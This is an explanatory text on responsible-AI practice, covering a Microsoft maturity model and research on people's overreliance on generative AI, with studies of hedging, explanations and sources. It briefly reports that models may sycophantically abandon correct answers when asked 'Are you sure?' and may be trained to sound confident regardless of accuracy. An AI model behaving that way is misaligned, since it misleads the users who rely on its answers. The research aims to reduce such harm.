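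| RAI Practice (9) | Accountability; external transparency; internal transparency; identifying, measuring, mitigating and monitoring risks (one dimension each); privacy; security |

Each dimension has five levels: latent, emerging, developing, realizing and leading. The categories form a pyramid with the organisation's foundations at the bottom, because a team can't do much about risks if its leaders have provided no policy, tools or time.

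Senior leaders and team members both rate their organisation on every dimension. A team reaches a level only when it meets all the criteria for that level and the ones below. Suppose Docket's director rates the company at level 4 for how early teams start on responsible AI, while its designers, who first saw Docket a week before launch, choose level 2. Vorvoreanu and colleagues would treat the disagreement itself as a sign that the company can improve. They advise against averaging the dimensions into one score, since excellent tools don't make up for a poor culture. They also say that choosing where to go next matters more than measuring the current level. Nobody, they add, should use the ratings to punish a team, which is sensible because people who expect punishment will rate themselves generously.

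The levels depend on expert opinion. An organisation at level 4 works in a way that specialists consider mature, but the interviews can't show whether its products harm fewer people. As of May 2023, the next step was a pilot inside Microsoft. The later conference paper, *Towards a Responsible AI Organizational Maturity Model* (2025), also reports 24 dimensions and 90 experts. It calls the framework "an initial step towards" a maturity model, which is more modest than the 2023 title.

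There is also no agreed maturity scale. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2025) presents another model from researchers at Stanford and the consultancy Accenture, so a company's level may depend on which model it picks.

### What Vorvoreanu teaches

Two of the 24 dimensions name UX, and none names any other product discipline. This may partly reflect who wrote the model, since it came from Aether's UX research and education group. It also matches what Vorvoreanu teaches. The advertised topics for her webinar *Responsible AI Is (Also) a UX Problem*, hosted by HeyMarvin, the software company that published her interview with Arora, included the dimensions most relevant to UX, tools for working across teams and the need for a common language about AI. Without a common language, people can agree in a meeting and mean different things. For example, a data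 scientist may use "bias" to mean a statistical error, while a lawyer hears an accusation of discrimination.

In the maturity model, Vorvoreanu and colleagues call collaboration the core driver of maturity. They reason that responsible AI involves trade-offs, which a team may not notice unless people with different perspectives are involved. They say no organisation should expect to reach the higher levels without first building up collaboration across disciplines. HeyMarvin advertised the webinar with a less careful slogan, that ethical AI "can't be done without UX designers".

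The same reasoning supports her complaint that companies involve UX staff too late. In *Create human-centered AI with the Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit*, the July 2021 launch webinar, Vorvoreanu and Amershi said the aim was to let an understanding of human needs drive development from beginning to end. Engineers need to learn that UX is more than visual polish, and UX staff need to learn enough about AI to be useful in an early technical meeting.

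### What gets in the way

Lack of time is the most familiar obstacle. The teams Hong and colleagues studied skipped prototyping partly because of deadlines. Microsoft's round-up of Aether research describes interviews and workshops at three technology companies whose AI teams were under pressure to release products in more countries. Practitioners struggled to find suitable data and fairness measures, partly because they couldn't tell who would use the products there. More time would help, but so would research in those countries.

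Lack of authority is another obstacle. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) cite a large body of research in which people who argued for more responsible technology met resistance from their leaders. The maturity model accounts for this by putting leadership at the base of its pyramid, but reading the model doesn't give a designer the power to change the leadership.

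In their own study of lack of interest, Nahar and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation in 2023 and interviewed some of its staff. A governance team there had written templates, workflows and training modules, but most data scientists ignored them. One skipped a template's sections on fairness and validation and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if someone made her. Another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

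The study covers one organisation, and the researchers worked from notes because they weren't allowed to record. Still, its finding is a serious problem for anyone whose remedy is better guidance. Giving the governance team more authority would get more forms filled in, but the people filling them in might not think any more carefully about harm.

Nahar and colleagues also suspect that existing tools work best for "champions", people who already want to do responsible-AI work, because they are more likely to volunteer for studies of the tools. The concern may also apply to Microsoft's work, since champions and other specialists helped shape the maturity model, and practitioners who agree to help develop a Workbook are probably keener than average.

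Nahar and colleagues' remedy is the "sticky story", a short invented account of an unexpected harm caused by the team's own product. They used a language model to write the stories and aimed to make them concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant. In their example, a company's AI system for scheduling lift repairs gives low priority to a rarely used accessibility lift, and the one disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours. A story for Docket might follow a Dublin employee who plans a return to work based on London's leave figure.

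They tested the stories on 29 practitioners, most of whom were not champions. People often rush the task of identifying harms, but those who read sticky stories spent about ten times as long on it as those who read ordinary ones, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The study measured attention and ideas, so it doesn't show that anyone went on to change a product. Stories chosen for severity and surprise could also draw a team towards dramatic harms and away from common ones, such as an outdated file. The effect may also fade as a team reads more of these stories. Nahar and colleagues make a similar criticism of games meant to teach AI ethics, which they say lose their appeal once the novelty wears off.

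## Finding and reducing overreliance on AI

Almost any AI product can do harm by giving a wrong answer that its user believes. Vorvoreanu's team at Aether has worked on this problem since at least June 2022, when Passi and Vorvoreanu reviewed about 60 papers in *Overreliance on AI* (2022). Policymakers were calling for people to oversee AI systems. This makes users, in the review's words, "the last line of defense against AI failures", but they can't fill that role if they accept whatever a system produces.

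In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (March 2024), Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu drew on about 50 more papers and concluded that generative AI makes overreliance a harder problem. Users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. Asking a language model "Are you sure?" can backfire, because it may apologise and abandon a correct answer, as in their example where the model changes its answer to say that the Taj Mahal is in Australia.

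In March 2025, Vorvoreanu and colleagues followed with lessons from Microsoft's own products. Microsoft published a framework for other product teams the same year.

### Why people miss the errors

In her September 2024 talk, Vorvoreanu described three problems: people have poor mental models of generative AI, such as thinking of it as web search; they aren't inclined to verify its outputs; and those who try find it difficult. She gave no figures, so it's hard to know how common each problem is.

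Many products display what she calls a "warning sticker", a line saying that AI-generated content might be incorrect. She thinks this is partly useful, since people seem to have learned the message. But the sticker doesn't mention that an answer may be incomplete. Docket, the invented workplace assistant, could accurately state how much leave the Dublin employee gets but omit that she must apply two months ahead, and she would miss the deadline. A sticker that appears on every answer also doesn't help her decide which ones to check.

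Vorvoreanu is also dissatisfied with lists of citations, which make an answer look more rigorous than it is. She would prefer designs that show how an answer relates to its underlying data, so that people can spot discrepancies and gaps.

Vorvoreanu cited Horvitz and Abby Sellen's argument that using generative AI requires a level of vigilance once expected only of trained professionals such as airline pilots. She asked how products could require less vigilance, rather than simply expecting people to try harder.

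### Measuring reliance

Suppose an employee asks an AI system 100 yes-or-no questions, and it answers 80 correctly.

| | She accepts | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 72 | 8 (under-reliance) |
| 20 wrong answers | 12 (overreliance) | 8 |

Passi and colleagues measure *correct AI reliance* as the percentage of right outputs that a user accepts, and *correct self-reliance* as the percentage of wrong outputs that the user rejects. A user who accepts 72 of 80 right outputs and rejects 8 of 20 wrong ones scores 90% on the first measure and 40% on the second. She makes 80 appropriate decisions in total, the same number she would have made by accepting every output without checking.

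The total counts all mistakes equally, but some may be worse than others. If rejecting a right answer means she has to call HR, and accepting a wrong one ruins her leave plans, she did better than someone who accepted everything.

Passi and colleagues take the two measures from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), which defines them more narrowly. Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise. They exclude cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Passi and colleagues count such cases as correct AI reliance when the shared answer is right.

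The choice of definition can change the diagnosis. Suppose the employee had written down her own answers first. On the 80 questions the AI got right, she was already right on 60. She was wrong on the other 20 and switched on 12 of them, so her AI reliance under the original definition is 12 out of 20, or 60%. On the 20 questions the AI got wrong, she started out right on 10 and kept her answer on 8, so her self-reliance is 80%. She looks gullible if judged by the simple percentages, but under the original definitions she seems to resist bad advice fairly well and to be slow to take good advice, which a designer would need to remedy differently.

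The simple version is easier to use, because few people write down an answer before asking a chatbot. Passi and colleagues also suggest checking whether the person and the AI together outperform either one alone. In this example they don't, because together they got 80 right, the same as the AI alone, while she would have got 70 by herself.

All these measures grade reliance by outcome. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes grading it by strategy instead. Accepting an answer is then appropriate if the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that kind of task, even if the answer later proves wrong. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. If unsure, the person should obviously accept the AI's answer, but under outcome grading that decision would count as inappropriate whenever the AI was wrong.

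Strategy grading is fairer to users, who don't know the right answer in advance. It also fits a point by Schemmer and colleagues that if an AI's errors have no pattern, people can't pick them out and should follow either the AI or their own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average. Judging case by case helps only when the errors follow a pattern. If Docket is reliable on IT questions and poor on leave, a good strategy is to accept its IT answers and check its leave answers. But the employee can follow that strategy only if someone has measured Docket's accuracy by subject and told her.

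### The 2025 framework, step by step

Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues (2025), including Vorvoreanu, wrote Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* for teams whose products draw on a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results. The first step is to assess the risk of overreliance.

The team first lists the mistakes the AI could make, including missing information and correct answers to a question the user didn't ask. It estimates how often they occur and how hard they are to notice. Rare mistakes can be harder to detect, so a low error rate isn't always reassuring. The team then considers the impact of accepting a mistake, which is greater for high-stakes tasks. Microsoft suggests imagining the news headline that would follow. Finally, the team considers which users are at higher risk, such as people who know little about AI or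 the subject, are new to the task, or generally trust AI. For Docket, the assessment would probably single out new employees, who may not know that leave differs between offices.

The team then works towards three goals, which Vorvoreanu and colleagues derived from the barriers they had seen in their studies:

| Goal | Possible mitigations | What to find out from users |
|---|---|---|
| Build realistic mental models | Introductory screens, disclaimers, messages while the user waits | Do people know that the system generates answers, and that a summary may be incomplete? |
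| Signal when to verify | Expressions of uncertainty, confirmation steps, AI critiques | Do people review and edit outputs before using them? |
| Make verification easier | Sources, explanations | Can people find these aids, are the aids accurate, and do they help people check? |

G1, G2 and G11 cover most of the first goal. For the second goal, Docket could flag only the answers that vary by office. The dated passage planned under G11 would also help with the third goal.

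The last step is testing with users, which Microsoft calls indispensable because many mitigations can backfire. It recommends measuring accuracy, time and satisfaction. Satisfaction alone is a poor guide, since people can be just as pleased with a convincing wrong answer.

### Testing "I'm not sure, but..."

Vorvoreanu co-wrote one of the main experimental papers on the second goal. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from real Copilot responses. Half of these answers were right. In two of the three groups, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

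First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised participants' accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The general hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. But people without any AI scored 74.2% and worked faster. Nearly all of them searched the web, while most people who saw AI answers didn't. When the AI was wrong, only 33.0% of those who saw unhedged answers got the question right, compared with 64.7% of those without AI.

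The experiment shows how strongly an AI's wrong answer can sway people who would have found the right one themselves. The AI was unusually bad, so the result doesn't mean that people would do better without a modern assistant.

The researchers also assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than others. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points on those it got right. If the same effects held for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, random hedging would add about 0.8 correct decisions per hundred and remove about 2.7. This calculation is rough and relies on an exploratory analysis, and the comparison between groups showed no such loss. Still, hedges would be far more useful if they appeared mainly on wrong answers. Passi and colleagues caution that a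 model's stated confidence does not reliably indicate whether it is correct.

An answer's wording also affects how much people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Kim and colleagues' participants still agreed with 73.4% of answers hedged in the first person, perhaps because each hedge came with a full answer and links. A team therefore can't assume that a phrase that worked in one product will work in another.

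### Explanations and sources

The best test for the third goal is in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Some of the researchers work at Microsoft, but Vorvoreanu was not a co-author. The researchers gave 308 people eight obscure factual questions with answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and the researchers recorded how often participants agreed with it.

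| Theta's response | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(Bare wrong answers did better than bare right ones because the researchers chose questions that people tend to get wrong.)

Explanations increased participants' agreement with Theta's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Without sources, participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7 and for right answers at 5.52, so they apparently couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. They agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%), though only three of the wrong answers had self-contradictory explanations.

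Sources helped people both when Theta was right and when it was wrong, but the results also support Microsoft's warning that the mere presence of sources can make people trust AI outputs more. Agreement with wrong answers fell by ten points, yet participants' average confidence in their final answers to those questions rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked a source answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't.

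These sources were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues expect that broken or irrelevant links wouldn't help and might hurt by making an answer look more trustworthy.

Sources alone reduced overreliance the most, but they aren't necessarily the best design, because the more accurate a system is, the more it matters that people accept its right answers. If the same rates held for a system that is right 80% of the time, people would get about 65% of questions right with sources alone and 69% with both.

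Newer work gives little reason to expect more from explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence.

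Fok and Weld's account of when explanations work is the most useful for designers. An explanation helps if checking it is easier than doing the task. If an AI only says that a maze has a way out, the user has to solve the maze to be sure, but if the AI draws the path, the user can simply follow it. Similarly, a dated passage from the Dublin policy helps Docket's user check an answer, but three fluent paragraphs on how Docket interpreted the question don't.

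### How mitigations backfire

Mitigations such as explanations and citations can backfire by making the product look more careful than it is. Passi and colleagues describe a study of "background explanations", which give users relevant outside facts. People who saw these explanations agreed with wrong outputs 47% of the time, compared with 61% for people who didn't see them. But incorrect explanations made people more confident in their own judgement.

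Kim and colleagues' 2024 results show little sign that hedging some answers makes the unhedged ones seem more reliable than they are. When an unhedged answer was wrong, people in the two hedging groups did about as well as people who never saw a hedge, or better.

Efforts to reduce overreliance can also put people off. *Cognitive forcing functions* are interruptions that make users stop and think, such as a delay, a question or an AI critique of the answer. In one study that Passi and colleagues cite, AI critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in summaries. But critiques can also lower people's opinion of good outputs, and they take effort to read.

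Suppose a stern warning leads the employee in the constructed case to reject four more wrong answers and four more right ones. Her correct self-reliance rises from 40% to 60%, so a team that measured only overreliance would see an improvement, but she still makes 80 appropriate decisions. Bo, Wan and Anderson found a similar result in *To rely or not to rely?* (2025), where 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, first alone and then with a language model's advice. The three interventions they tested reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. In some settings, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after failing to rely on it when they should have.

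### Unreliable sources, open questions and agents

The framework's restriction to reliable sources excludes a lot, including real company files that are out of date. An employee who clicked the link to Docket's outdated Leave Policy would have found the same wrong figure there and taken it as confirmation.

Many questions also have no known correct answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, argue that measuring whether users accept or reject the AI's advice fails in long conversations, where a user may take an argument from the AI but ignore its recommendation. They suggest asking instead whether the person achieved their goal and whether their wellbeing suffered. That suits career or relationship advice better, though the outcome may take months to become clear, and other things will have affected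 it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also cites earlier research suggesting that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

Ibrahim and colleagues also assign responsibility more widely than the framework does. Human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, so training can make a model sound confident regardless of accuracy. The company that trains the model has to fix that. Ibrahim and colleagues support educating users, but expect diminishing returns if products keep encouraging overreliance. Kim and Liao, who worked on both experiments above, are co-authors, so this judgement comes partly from the same research community.

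They consider the objection that the problem will shrink as AI improves, and reply that the remaining errors will be harder to detect. This is plausible, but it also weakens the case for asking users to look for them. Suppose the AI in the constructed case becomes 95% accurate and the employee still accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. She would average 87.5 appropriate decisions per hundred, while accepting every answer would give 95. For routine questions, she should probably stop checking. For a medical dose or a legal filing, where one accepted error can outweigh many needless checks, having a trained person or a separate system check the answer would be safer than depending on a tired user.

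Overreliance is hardest to reduce with agents. Microsoft notes that the risk is higher when an AI can act before the user has a chance to review anything, but the framework offers little specifically for that situation. Even an approval step may fail. If Docket asks an employee to approve every email, she may soon click "yes" without reading. Asking only about actions that could have serious consequences or are hard to undo would interrupt her less, but the product team would have to decide in advance which actions those are. The experiments by Kim and colleagues don't show how well this would work, because their participants only answered questions.
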